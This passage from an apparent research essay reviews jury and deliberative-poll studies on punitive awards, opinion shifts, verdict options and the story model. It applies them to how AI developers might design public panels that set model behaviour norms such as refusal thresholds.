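Exxon helped fund the research while fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Schkade and colleagues disclosed the support and wrote that Exxon was not responsible for their analysis or conclusions. But the conclusions suited companies in Exxon's position, because the researchers argued that their findings strengthened the case for letting judges or administrative bodies, rather than juries, set punitive damages. The US Supreme Court declined to rely on this body of research when it ruled on the award in 2008, because Exxon had partly funded it.

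*Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003) reviews a book that collects this experiment and related ones. Feigenson refused to prejudge the work by its sponsor and accepted that deliberation had increased both the size and the variability of awards, but objected to how the researchers interpreted such results. Feigenson thought they used slanted language, neglected data on real punitive awards, and judged juries mainly by whether their awards would deter companies efficiently. Punitive damages also exist to express a community's view that someone behaved reprehensibly. A jury that becomes angrier after discussing an ignored safety rule may be serving that purpose.

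Schkade and colleagues concede that without an independent theory of the correct award, nobody can show that awards after discussion are worse than the ones jurors favoured before it. They object instead that the awards are unpredictable, because companies that behaved equally badly should not pay very different amounts.

It is less clear how unpredictable real awards are. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found in 1997 that the compensation in a case predicted its punitive award fairly well. Schkade and colleagues reply that this holds on a logarithmic scale, but that similar cases can still end in small or huge awards in dollars. They also think they may have underestimated the variation by fixing the compensation at $200,000, because real juries set that figure themselves and then use it as a starting point for the punitive award.

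The unanimity rule might also explain the result, since a juror with an extreme view could refuse to compromise until the others gave in. Schkade and colleagues think this is unlikely, because so many juries matched or exceeded their harshest member. Their answer is incomplete, because a stubborn juror could bring the others up to the highest starting figure, though not easily beyond it, and the 21 per cent includes both juries that matched that figure and juries that exceeded it. The researchers accept that a different decision rule might have changed the results somewhat.

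### What happens in Deliberative Polls

Deliberative Polls show very different results. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues analysed 21 of them, held in Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The 5,736 participants met in 372 small groups to discuss subjects ranging from health care to foreign policy. The researchers treated each group's opinions on each issue as one observation, which gave them 2,601 group-issue pairs.

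Luskin and colleagues put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and looked for three effects. Homogenization means that the members' opinions become less spread out. Polarization means that the group's mean moves towards whichever end of the scale was nearer at the start. Domination means that the mean moves towards the initial opinion of the group's more advantaged members, such as its men or its richer members. If m₁ and m₂ are a group's mean before and after discussion, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, then:

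homogenization = s₁ − s₂

polarization = (m₂ − m₁) × S, where S is 1 if m₁ is above 0.5 and −1 if it is below

domination = (m₂ − m₁) × R, where R is 1 if the advantaged members' initial mean is above m₁ and −1 if it is below

For example, a group that moves from 0.60 to 0.65 has a polarization score of 0.05. If the men in the group began at 0.70, the group has also moved towards them, so it scores 0.05 for domination by gender. The domination score doesn't measure whether the men talked most or persuaded anyone.

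| Effect | Share of group-issue pairs | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination (by gender, education, income, or all three) | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

Groups therefore moved away from the nearer extreme slightly more often than towards it. The average movement was tiny. If five people in a group of twenty that starts at 0.6 each moved 0.1 towards neutral, the change would be bigger. The scores for separate groups also clustered near zero, so the small averages aren't the result of large movements in opposite directions cancelling out.

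Participants did change their answers, by an average of about 0.2, or a fifth of the scale, but these changes did not consistently push groups towards an extreme.

Luskin and colleagues take this as a sign that participants mostly weighed the merits of the arguments, because they would expect social pressure to produce all three effects strongly. They also suggest that the slight moderation corrected distortions people had brought from everyday life. That is speculative, since nobody can observe what participants would think with unlimited information and time. The researchers also have a stake in the outcome, because one of them, James Fishkin, created the Deliberative Poll.

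### Large public meetings on the US budget

On 26 June 2010, the organisation AmericaSpeaks held an event called "Our Budget, Our Economy" in nineteen American cities. Nearly 3,000 people spent the day discussing how to reduce the federal deficit, at tables of about ten with a trained moderator and balanced reading material. Organisers seated people at random within each city, so some tables were by chance more conservative or more liberal than others. This let researchers measure how the mix of opinions at a table affected the people at it.

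Participants moved in the direction their table leaned, and the effect was large. But the researchers found no sign that conservatives responded especially strongly to conservative tables, or liberals to liberal ones, as they should have if like-minded people make each other extreme. They got the same result from a 2007 event on health care in California. People who found the budget discussion informative often moved against their own side, with liberals becoming more willing to cut programmes and conservatives more willing to tax the rich.

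This is only partly reassuring. Sitting at a conservative table still moved people to the right compared with sitting at a liberal one, so their final opinions depended partly on random seating. Participants also started with a shared goal, reducing the deficit, which probably made them more willing to accept the other side's proposals. A panel asked whether an AI should write erotica might not have a shared goal.

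### Do people change places?

Averages and spreads can miss much of what happens in a discussion. Suppose everyone on a panel moves halfway towards the panel's average. Opinions are now closer together, but the person who most favoured a norm still favours it most. Alternatively, some supporters might become sceptics and some sceptics supporters, leaving the same overall spread. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reordering "opinion mixing" and measure it with a statistic called Kendall's tau:

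τ = (pairs of people in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if everyone keeps their place relative to everyone else, and it falls as more pairs of people swap places. Goyal and colleagues applied it to Meta's 2023 forum on AI chatbots and to a larger Meta forum in 2022 on safety and governance in virtual worlds, which had participants from 32 countries. Both forums had control groups who answered the same survey twice without deliberating. Tau was lower among deliberators than among controls on 97 per cent of the questions in 2022 and 93 per cent in 2023.

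Deliberation had a consistent but small effect. In 2023 the median tau was 0.327 for people who deliberated and 0.385 for the control group, which means that about 66 per cent of pairs of people kept their order after deliberation, compared with 69 per cent without it. Goyal and colleagues see the reordering as a sign that people engaged with the substance of the discussion. It may be, but confusion would also reorder people.

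Among people who deliberated in Meta's 2022 forum, opinions spread out on 28 of 71 questions and converged on 43. In the control group, who answered the survey twice without deliberating, opinions spread out on only two. Discussion therefore seems to have increased some disagreements and reduced others, but some convergence happens without it. Luskin and colleagues looked only at people who had deliberated, so the slight homogenization they found in Deliberative Polls may be partly an effect of repeating the survey.

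Goyal and colleagues also studied what was said in a 2021 forum on political and climate reforms, held with 38 American colleges and universities. An AI model scored 6,232 statements for how far they supported a proposal, whether they were new, and whether the speaker gave examples or anecdotes. Members of groups that heard more supportive statements moved further towards the proposal, even if they had said nothing about it themselves. The link was stronger when speakers gave examples, but novelty made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the argument-pool theory, which predicts that new arguments will be especially persuasive. These findings are only correlations, however, and an anecdote can persuade people without being typical.

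### What could explain the contrast?

Luskin and colleagues attribute the mild results of Deliberative Polls largely to their design. Organisers assign a random sample of the public to mixed groups, give everyone balanced briefing materials, and let them question experts. Moderators discourage public votes. Participants don't have to reach a decision, and they give their final opinions in an anonymous questionnaire.

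Random assignment and balanced information cannot be the whole explanation, because the Phoenix researchers also assigned jurors at random and included closing arguments from each side in most of the written cases. But a random group contains a mix of opinions only if the public is divided. In the allergy pill case, about nine in ten individuals wanted punitive damages of at least $50,000, so nearly any six of them would lean the same way. Policy questions often divide people more evenly, so the arguments raised in discussion are less likely to be one-sided.

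The required verdict is a more plausible cause, because it puts pressure on dissenters. The Phoenix researchers compared private opinions with a joint verdict, while Luskin and colleagues compared private opinions before and after discussion. A juror might have accepted $4 million to finish on time and still have thought $1 million was right. But Schkade and colleagues cite a 1976 review by David Myers and Helmut Lamm, which found that groups shift about equally whether or not they have to make a decision.

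Facilitators may also matter. The Phoenix juries had half an hour and nobody to draw out quiet members or ask for the other side of the argument. But the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate a facilitator's effect, and Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on the effects of particular design features. Goyal and colleagues cite a broader 2023 analysis of eighty papers, in which about half reported that deliberation increased polarization and about half that it decreased it.

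### Which AI exercises resemble which setting?

Anthropic's 2023 vote and OpenAI's 2025 ranking study had no discussion, so they resemble the private judgements that the Phoenix jurors wrote down before deliberating. But participants in Anthropic's exercise read statements by other members of the public, and learning what others think can shift opinions even without discussion. Neither developer asked people the same questions before and after, so we don't know whether opinions shifted.

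Meta's forums, which are Deliberative Polls, provide the best evidence on how opinions about AI change. In 2023, opinions among people who deliberated converged on 40 of the 44 questions, and the median fall in variance was 9.3 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent in the control group. On 38 of the questions, people with extreme views also softened them slightly more than the control group did. Discussion helped some people form an opinion, as the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2 to 5.9 per cent but barely changed in the control group.

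Snohomish County's assembly falls between the two settings. Its members were randomly selected, as in a Deliberative Poll, but had to make joint decisions, as jurors do. Their strong consensus could have come from persuasion, pressure or views they already shared. Only surveys of their private opinions before and after the discussion could distinguish these explanations.

An AI panel would most resemble the Phoenix juries if it had to agree on a number with no upper limit. For example, a developer might ask how many harmless users a model may wrongly turn away to stop one dangerous answer. One member might say ten and another a thousand, even if they are equally worried about the danger. Anyone who wants a higher number can say that a life is worth more inconvenience than that, and this argument is hard to answer without seeming callous. If the same panel rated the seriousness of the danger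 from 0 to 8, discussion might still make its rating more extreme, but the scale would limit how far it could move.

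## Which questions get the same answer from different panels?

Whether two panels agree depends partly on how organisers ask the question. In an experiment on punitive damages, simulated juries largely agreed about which companies had behaved worst, but often set very different awards for the same case. Two citizens' juries that followed the same programme in different English cities agreed about AI in hospitals but not in hiring.

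### The outrage and awards study

In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein tested whether people who agree about how wrong an act was also agree about how much the wrongdoer should pay. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid each $35. Exxon funded both this study and the later experiment with 509 juries.

The researchers wrote ten short personal injury cases in which a customer sued a company. Each case had versions with a medium-sized company and a large one, and four cases also varied how badly the customer was hurt, which made 28 versions in all. Each participant judged one version of each case, and read that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and another rated how severely the company should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to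 6. A third group named an amount of punitive damages in dollars.

Different demographic groups ranked the cases in almost the same order. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) reports the correlations between groups' average punishment ratings, where 1 means the averages rose and fell together perfectly from case to case. The correlation was 0.97 between men and women, 0.98 between Black and white participants, and about 0.99 between income groups. Women were slightly harsher, by 0.37 points on the punishment scale, so a panel with more women might give higher ratings but rank the cases in the same order.

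But averages over hundreds of people hide a lot of individual disagreement, and a panel has far fewer members. To see how consistent small panels would be, the researchers built "synthetic juries" from the answers. For each of the 28 case versions, a computer formed a new jury by drawing twelve participants' answers at random, and took the median as its verdict. These 28 verdicts made up one set. The researchers made 60 sets for each type of answer and correlated every set with every other. The typical correlation measures how well one round of juries predicts the verdicts of a new round on the same cases. They also repeated this with juries of thirty.

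| Type of answer | Correlation, juries of 12 | Correlation, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Award in dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Dollar awards were so inconsistent that one jury's punishment ratings predicted another jury's awards better than the first jury's awards did (0.51 compared with 0.42). In the case with the highest punishment ratings, the median award was $2 million, but the 95 per cent range was $500,000 to $15 million.

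The correlation could be 0.89 even if juries disagreed on some close comparisons. Average punishment ratings ranged from about 0.5 to just over 5, and almost any panel could rank cases that far apart. But twelve of the 28 versions had average ratings between 4.70 and 5.14, and two sets of juries could have ranked those twelve quite differently without lowering the correlation much. Similarly, panels would probably agree more when comparing a helpful AI reply with an abusive one than when comparing two decent replies.

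The synthetic juries also never deliberated. When real groups did so in the 509-jury experiment, their ratings were again much more consistent than their awards. But the median of the members' private opinions predicted the verdict poorly, as Sunstein (2024) acknowledges in *The outrage heuristic*. The simulation is therefore better evidence about which questions produce agreement than about what a deliberating jury would decide.

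### Scales with no reference point

Sunstein and colleagues trace the inconsistency to the dollar scale. The outrage and punishment scales were bounded, with a verbal description at each end. A dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit. Psychologists who use an unbounded scale in the laboratory usually supply a reference point, called a modulus. For example, they might play one sound, tell participants to call its loudness 5, and ask them to rate other sounds in proportion.

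Without a modulus, people invent their own. One juror might award $200,000 in one case and $500,000 in another, while a second juror might award $10,000 and $25,000 in the same two cases. The ratio is the same, so the two jurors may agree completely about how the cases compare. But courts use a different jury for each case, as the simulation did, so a difference between two awards may reflect only the jurors' different starting points.

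In 1997, Michael Saks and colleagues tested whether giving people reference points would reduce the variation in pain-and-suffering awards. Depending on the condition, participants learned the average award for that type of injury, the range that contained 80 per cent of awards, both, or the awards in four similar cases. According to Sunstein and colleagues, variation fell dramatically in every condition.

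Their own proposal is to have juries rate the conduct and then convert the ratings into money. They estimated a formula of this form:

award = a × rating^b

They chose a and b to fit the typical ratings and awards of the whole sample, separately for medium and large companies. In 25 of the 28 cases, a jury's converted rating came closer to the public's median award than a dollar jury's award did, and in the typical case its error was less than half as large. The comparison somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because the researchers fitted and tested it on the same participants' answers.

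The choice of who supplies the formula affects who decides the award. If it comes from a survey of the public, the award still reflects popular opinion about money. If experts supply it, jurors decide how bad the conduct was and experts decide what sum would punish it properly. An AI developer could use either method to turn a panel's ratings into settings for a model.

The type of answer also affected which facts mattered. Awards averaged about $1.01 million against large companies and $526,000 against medium-sized ones, but company size had no significant effect on ratings of outrage or punishment. Worse injuries raised awards and slightly raised punishment ratings, but did not affect outrage ratings. Panels that rate how badly an AI behaved might therefore rank incidents differently from panels that decide what the developer should do about them.

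Even on a bounded scale, ratings depend on what else people have seen. Participants judged their first case alone and then nine more together. Cases judged alone received ratings nearer the middle of the scale, while comparison made serious cases seem more serious and mild ones milder. Devine and colleagues cite a similar effect in 40 close criminal trials. Juries convicted less often if they included members who had previously heard a case with especially strong prosecution evidence. Two panels rating AI replies could likewise rate the same reply differently because one had just read something much worse. Showing every panel the same examples would remove this source of disagreement, though it may not make the judgments better. In *Is incoherence outrageous?*, Sunstein reports an objection from the legal scholar Mark Kelman that people may often judge a case better without considering how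 it fits among other cases.

### Are real awards more predictable?

Court records look more orderly than the experiment. *The Predictability of Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Goerdt and colleagues, 1997) analysed a year of jury trials in 45 of the most populous American counties and found that punitive awards rose strongly with compensatory ones. It found the same pattern in 25 years of awards from Cook County, Illinois, and from California. *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, LaFountain and colleagues) found a strikingly similar relationship in cases that judges decided. That similarity concerns the typical award, not how widely awards vary around it.

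In *Variability in Punitive Damages* (2010), Wells, Eisenberg and Heise call it paradoxical that the US Supreme Court acknowledged this kind of evidence in the Exxon case and still worried that juries were unpredictable. In their reply to Eisenberg and two co-authors, the experimenters describe the real-world evidence from courts as a "mixed verdict" on their claims and say they have few significant disagreements with their critics.

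The findings are compatible. Fixing compensation at $200,000 removed a starting point that real juries seem to use, and awards can follow a strong overall pattern even when similar cases get very different amounts. For example, a formula that is usually right to within a factor of ten would easily separate $10,000 awards from $100 million ones, but when it predicts $1 million, the company could still pay $100,000 or $10 million. Each real case also has only one jury, so court records cannot show how often a second jury would have chosen the same amount.

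A shared reference point can make panels consistent even if it is a poor guide. Suppose a developer tells every panel that its current model refuses 2 per cent of requests, then asks what the figure should be. The panels would probably give similar answers, mostly because they had all started from 2 per cent.

### Adding an option can change the verdict

Panels that choose from a list avoid unbounded scales, but their answers depend on which options are on the list. In a 1978 study by Hamilton, which Devine and colleagues review, some mock juries could choose only between "not guilty" and "guilty of premeditated murder". Others could also choose "guilty of unpremeditated murder". Juries with only two options convicted less often. This is reasonable if some jurors believed the defendant had killed the victim without planning to, because with two options they had to overstate the crime or acquit.

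A 1986 experiment by Savitsky and Lindblom produced larger changes. They gave juries strong or weak evidence against the defendant and varied whether two mental illness verdicts were available.

| Verdicts available | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty; not guilty | All convicted | All acquitted |
| The same, plus not guilty by reason of insanity | Most convicted | All chose not guilty by reason of insanity |
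| The same, plus guilty but mentally ill | All chose guilty but mentally ill | Most chose guilty but mentally ill |

When the evidence was weak, every jury given two verdict options acquitted, but most juries given four returned some kind of guilty verdict, even though "not guilty" was still available. Jurors may have taken the extra options as a sign that the defendant's mental state was the main issue, or divided juries may have used them to compromise.

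The effect of adding a verdict option can also depend on how the instructions are worded. Koch and Devine found in 1999 that adding a lesser charge raised the conviction rate when the judge left "reasonable doubt" undefined, but not when the instructions defined it as being "firmly convinced". The severity of the penalty seems to matter less, although there is little research on it. In one experiment, conviction rates were almost the same whether the penalty was a $500 fine or 25 years in prison.

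A panel that can choose only whether an AI should answer fully or refuse might choose refusal, while a similar panel that can also choose an answer with a warning might pick that. Both panels may prefer the warning, so their different choices don't necessarily mean they disagree. The developer who writes the options partly determines the result, so a fair test of whether panels agree has to give them all the same options.

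### Two citizens' juries on explainable AI

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the systems less accurate. Health researchers at the University of Manchester commissioned the juries with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. According to HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, the organisers designed the juries as a comparison, with the same agenda, expert witnesses and facilitators but different members of the public.

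van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report that 451 people applied. The organisers, who found most of the jurors through a job website, chose 18 for each jury to match England's population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also aimed to match public opinion about automated decisions, which removes one way in which two panels could differ by chance. Each juror received £500 for five days' work.

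On the first two days, witnesses explained the law and the trade-off, and one expert argued for accuracy and another for explanations. On the next two days, the juries considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution. As ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) sets out, each scenario offered the same three systems. Jurors discussed them in small groups and then voted anonymously. These are the combined votes of both juries:

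| Scenario | System A (explains fully, right 75% of the time) | System B (explains partly, right 85% of the time) | System C (explains nothing, right 95% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job shortlisting | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offender rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Both juries strongly favoured accuracy in the health scenarios. Even if all five people who chose system B for strokes had sat on the same 18-person jury, the other 13 jurors would still have chosen system C. Jurors reasoned that an accurate diagnosis could save a life and that an explanation could come later.

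The juries differed on job applicants. In Manchester each system got six votes, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose system B. The other Coventry votes, calculated from the totals, were one for system A and three for system C. If all 36 votes had been independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 2 per cent of the time in any one scenario, and about 8 per cent of the time in at least one of four. But the jurors had talked to each other, so a few persuasive people in Coventry could account for much of the difference. The question may also have been harder to settle, because jurors doubted that there was one best person for a job and so saw less value in accuracy here.

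van der Veer and colleagues describe the two juries' votes as comparable in the other three scenarios. Similar votes do not guarantee the same winner, however. For offender rehabilitation, system A led system B by only two votes overall, so one jury could have put A first and the other B. A developer that needs a single answer should care about the size of the lead as well as the similarity of the votes.

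The wording of the question also affected the answers. In the kidney scenario, 13 of the 36 jurors said that an explanation was at least fairly important, but 33 chose the system that gave none. Asking people whether something is important doesn't show how much they would give up for it. In a separate survey, 88 per cent of physicians preferred explainable AI, perhaps partly because they weren't asked to give up any accuracy for it.

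The juries' agreement about hospitals also doesn't prove that they were right, because both saw the same materials and any slant in those materials could have pushed them in the same direction. Some experts reject the assumption that a system must be less accurate to be explainable, and the ICO concedes that the materials may have overemphasised accuracy and left out how robust the systems were. The health scenarios featured a kidney patient and a stroke support worker, while the other scenarios featured people who would use the systems to make decisions about others.

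Other juries offer only rough comparisons. Data Saves Lives, a British health data website, describes another pair of juries that shared witnesses and facilitators. They considered eight uses of patient data, including software to help diagnose sepsis. The Royal Society of Arts (RSA) ran juries on AI in health care, criminal justice and recruitment. Its *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* reports that the health jury worried AI would lack empathy. The Manchester and Coventry juries could not express that concern by choosing between levels of accuracy and explanation. On recruitment, the RSA's participants also worried about a lack of explanations, but wanted an outside body to audit employers.

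Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots put questions to people in four countries, but differences between countries would reflect national opinion as well as chance in who was selected. The small discussion groups within each country might be more useful. Researchers could compare these groups' results on the same question to estimate how much groups from one population vary.

### What should developers ask panels to do?

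The evidence suggests that panels would give more repeatable answers if they ranked concrete responses than if they set thresholds, weights or exact rule text. This is an inference, because the punitive damages study was about injuries, not AI, and the Manchester and Coventry juries chose from fixed options, with no comparison group that had to set a number.

Suppose a developer asks a panel how likely a user must be to intend harm before a model should refuse a request. Percentages have an upper limit, but most plausible answers are close to zero. One member might say "one in a thousand" and another "one in a million" when both mean "rarely". The developer could instead show the panel ten reference requests in order of danger and ask where a new one belongs. Sunstein and colleagues suggest a similar method for juries, which would rank a new case among a preselected set.

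Weights on values have the same problem, because "privacy matters three times as much as helpfulness" has no obvious unit. The argument is less certain for rule text. Two panels would almost never write the same sentence, but different sentences could still have the same effect on a model.

Ranking also won't produce agreement where people want different things. Sunstein and colleagues claim moral consensus only for product liability cases, and leave open whether people would agree as much about sexual harassment or racial discrimination. A panel's ranking of replies about a contested religious practice might depend heavily on who was selected for it.

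Researchers could test the inference by recruiting 30 panels of 12 people from the same population and randomly assigning ten panels to each of three tasks. All the panels would receive the same briefing on 20 requests, including an expert estimate of how likely each was to lead to harm. Ten panels would compare an answer to each request with a refusal and choose the better reply. Ten would each set a single probability of harm above which the model should refuse. The other ten would each write a rule, and independent readers would apply it to the requests without knowing which panel had written it.

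Each panel would then make 20 decisions to answer or refuse. Researchers could calculate how often two panels with the same task made the same decisions, using kappa to correct for agreement by chance. They could also offer ten more panels a third reply, which answers with a warning, to see how much an extra option changes the ranking.

If the inference is right, the panels that ranked replies should agree with one another most. The inference would be wrong if panels chose very different thresholds but still made the same decisions. That could happen if every request were clearly safe or clearly dangerous, so the test would need many borderline requests.

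## How do jurors turn evidence into a judgment?

Jurors seem to make sense of a trial by turning the evidence into a story about who did what and why. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed this theory, called the story model, and Devine and colleagues describe it as the most widely adopted account of how individual jurors reason. If members of an AI panel think this way, a developer could change their answer by telling the same facts differently or by choosing which cases they see.

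### From evidence to verdict

Trial evidence reaches jurors out of order and with gaps. A neighbour describes the evening of a killing, a pathologist describes the wound, and perhaps nobody saw the crucial moment. As Pennington and Hastie (1987) explain in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, jurors begin by arranging events into a story, a causal sequence in which something happens to a person, who forms a goal, acts on it and brings about a result. They infer what is missing from what they know about similar events and what they expect a complete story to contain. They then base their verdict on this story rather than on the original evidence.

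Jurors also have to learn the verdict categories, mostly from the judge's instructions at the end of the trial. Each category works like a checklist covering who did it, their state of mind, the circumstances and the act. Jurors' existing ideas about a crime can interfere with learning its category. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, give the example of kidnapping, which makes many people think of a stolen child and a ransom note. Jurors convict less often when a kidnapping doesn't match that image.

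Finally, the juror matches the story to a verdict category. For example, a juror may have to decide whether a man who was "pinned against a wall" was "unable to escape", as the law of self-defence requires. If the story doesn't meet every requirement for a guilty verdict beyond a reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit.

### What makes a story convincing

The 1995 trial of O.J. Simpson, a former American football star accused of murdering Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman, illustrates the qualities jurors look for. Hastie and Pennington analysed it in *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996).

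Coverage is how much of the evidence a story accounts for. In O. J. Simpson's murder trial, the prosecution's story accounted for the blood at the scene, in Simpson's car and on socks in his bedroom. But the defence's story, in which a racist detective planted evidence, also accounted for much of that blood.

A story's coherence depends on its consistency, plausibility and completeness. A consistent story contradicts neither itself nor the evidence the juror believes, a plausible one fits what the juror knows about the world, and a complete one has no important part missing, such as a motive. Plausibility depends on the juror's experience. Hastie and Pennington think Black jurors found it easier than white jurors did to believe that police had planted evidence against O. J. Simpson, because Black jurors or their relatives had more often had bad encounters with the police. The prosecution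 tried to complete its story by presenting Simpson's past violence against Nicole Brown Simpson as part of the motive, but several jurors saw no connection between that violence and the murders.

Uniqueness means that only one coherent story is available. A juror who can construct two should be less confident in either. Goodness of fit is how closely the accepted story matches the checklist for a verdict, and a poor match also lowers confidence.

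Hastie and Pennington call their analysis speculative. They already knew the verdict, and a theory with this many parts could probably have explained a conviction too, so experiments are a better test of it.

### The main experiments

In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) showed a filmed murder trial to people from jury pools, then interviewed them about their individual verdicts. Jurors who chose different verdicts had built different stories of what happened, but they did not differ systematically in how they understood the verdict categories or applied the standard of proof. Because the interviews might have prompted people to tell stories, the researchers then ran a memory test. People were more likely to recognise a sentence as evidence if it belonged to the story behind their own verdict, even when the sentence had never appeared in the trial.

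That result suggests that people build stories without prompting, but they might do so only to justify a verdict they have already reached. To find out whether stories affect verdicts, Pennington and Hastie changed how easy each side's story was to build. They played 130 students a recorded summary of a murder trial, with 50 sentences of prosecution evidence followed by 50 of defence evidence. Each side's sentences came either in story order, which followed the original events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the real trial. These are the percentages who chose "guilty":

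| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Every student heard the same evidence, but the conviction rate was 47 percentage points higher when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order than when only the defence's was. When both sides used the same order, the advantage largely cancelled out. The percentages are rough because each condition had only about 32 students. The students also decided alone, so we can't tell from the experiment whether deliberation would have reduced the effect.

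Students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident in their verdicts, although under the theory two well-told stories should have made them less sure. Pennington and Hastie acknowledge that they had not predicted this.

*The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) reports an unpublished experiment in which 75 per cent of mock jurors convicted when an opening statement introduced the prosecution's story, compared with 40 per cent when it introduced the defence's. Hastie also asked twenty students to think aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative, three relied mainly on the legal requirements, and two fitted no category. Only one of the twenty fully considered every requirement in the judge's instructions. The students often had to infer a company's motive, and those who held it liable most commonly settled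 on greed.

### When a jury has several stories

Jurors bring their separate stories into the discussion. Holstein (1985), in *Jurors' Interpretations and Jury Decision Making*, recorded 48 mock juries of five or six people, 279 in total. In every jury, somebody described what had "really happened", and three quarters discussed more than one version. Juries that considered more interpretations took longer and were less likely to reach a unanimous verdict.

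Holstein found signs that juries with more interpretations of the evidence had more trouble agreeing, even when those interpretations supported the same verdict. Two jurors who both want to acquit may disagree about whether the defendant was absent or acted in self-defence, and each account may make the other less convincing. But the finding is a correlation, and juries that already disagreed may have produced more interpretations because they kept arguing.

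### Rival accounts of juror reasoning

One alternative is that jurors reason roughly like statisticians. Under Bayes' theorem, they would start with some odds of guilt and update them with each piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if guilty / probability of the evidence if innocent)

Suppose the odds of guilt are 1 to 4, and a juror hears testimony six times as likely if the defendant is guilty rather than innocent. The odds rise to 6 to 4, a probability of 60 per cent. If the next piece of evidence is half as likely if the defendant is guilty, the odds fall to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. The order of the two pieces doesn't change the final figure, so this account has trouble explaining the results of the story-order experiment. Poor memory for jumbled evidence might have reconciled the account with those results, but Pennington and Hastie later found that people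 remembered the evidence equally well however easy the story was to build.

A looser version is the "meter" model, in which jurors keep a running total of how strongly they believe in guilt. Hastie accepts that simple averaging formulas can describe jurors' overall judgments, and that they fit better than Bayesian ones. In later experiments, people who gave one judgment at the end behaved as the story model predicts, while people who gave a new judgment after each block of evidence behaved more as the meter model predicts. A developer could therefore get a different kind of reasoning from a panel by asking for a score after each fact instead of one decision at the end.

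Jurors may instead simply react to details that trigger their prejudices. Hastie and Pennington find this hard to rule out in the Simpson case, and they concede that they had not studied extremely violent crimes or racially and politically charged cases. This is a serious gap for anyone applying their research to AI, because the norms that most need public input often concern politics, sex or religion.

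### Do people adjust their values to fit their verdict?

Research on coherence poses the most important challenge for AI panels. It suggests that people reason from the conclusion back to the evidence, as well as from the evidence to the conclusion. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) had students act as judges in an invented lawsuit. An investor had posted a negative message online about a software company, which then collapsed and sued him for libel. Some of the arguments were about facts, such as whether his message had caused the collapse. Others were about policy and law, such as whether society should regulate speech on the internet, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system.

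In one study, students rated several arguments from −5 to 5, then read about a lawsuit between an investor and a company in which the same arguments came up. They split almost evenly on the verdict, 26 for the company and 22 for the investor, but three quarters chose one of the top two levels on a five-point confidence scale. Their ratings of the arguments had shifted to support the verdict they reached. They also misremembered their original ratings as closer to their final ones than they were.

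*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports stronger evidence that people's conclusions can affect how they see the facts. Assigning participants a verdict, instead of letting them choose one, strongly affected how they evaluated the facts. In *The Coherence Effect*, Simon, Stenstrom and Read write that, in general, the considerations that favour the emerging choice grow stronger and the rest weaken.

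These findings make it harder to interpret what a panel says about its values. If members decide that a chatbot should answer a request and then say that free speech matters a lot, the decision itself may have strengthened that belief. A developer that wrote the principle into its model specification could overstate how much the panel cared about free speech in general.

The coherence account doesn't necessarily contradict the story model. In *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model*, researchers entered jurors' stories into a computer program that searches for the most coherent set of beliefs, and its verdicts matched the jurors'.

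### Can a good story mislead?

In *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* (2013), the legal scholar Lisa Kern Griffin argues that the story model is incomplete because jurors combine stories with more analytical reasoning. She also worries that when jurors do rely on stories, a familiar one can override doubts that have a stronger basis in the evidence.

Griffin's example is Mark Jensen, whom a Wisconsin jury convicted in 2008 of murdering his wife Julie. Before she died of poisoning, she had left a neighbour a letter that named her husband as the first suspect if anything happened to her. One juror called the letter a "clear road map" to conviction. The defence argued that she was depressed, had discovered his affair and had killed herself in a way that would frame him. The letter arguably fits that story too. The case doesn't prove that the prosecution's story misled the jury, since that story may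 have been right.

Griffin also describes an account by Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen in which jurors compare the available explanations and choose the one that would best explain the evidence if it were true. Like the story model, this account emphasizes the evidence as a whole, but the explanation jurors choose need not be a good narrative.

Using more of the evidence may also not make people more confident. In *Evidence coverage and argument skills*, people on jury duty were asked to justify their verdicts in two shortened trials. The amount of evidence they used helped predict which verdict they chose, but the most certain people did not use the most evidence. A panel member's certainty is therefore a poor sign of how much of the briefing they considered.

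### A distressed user, told three ways

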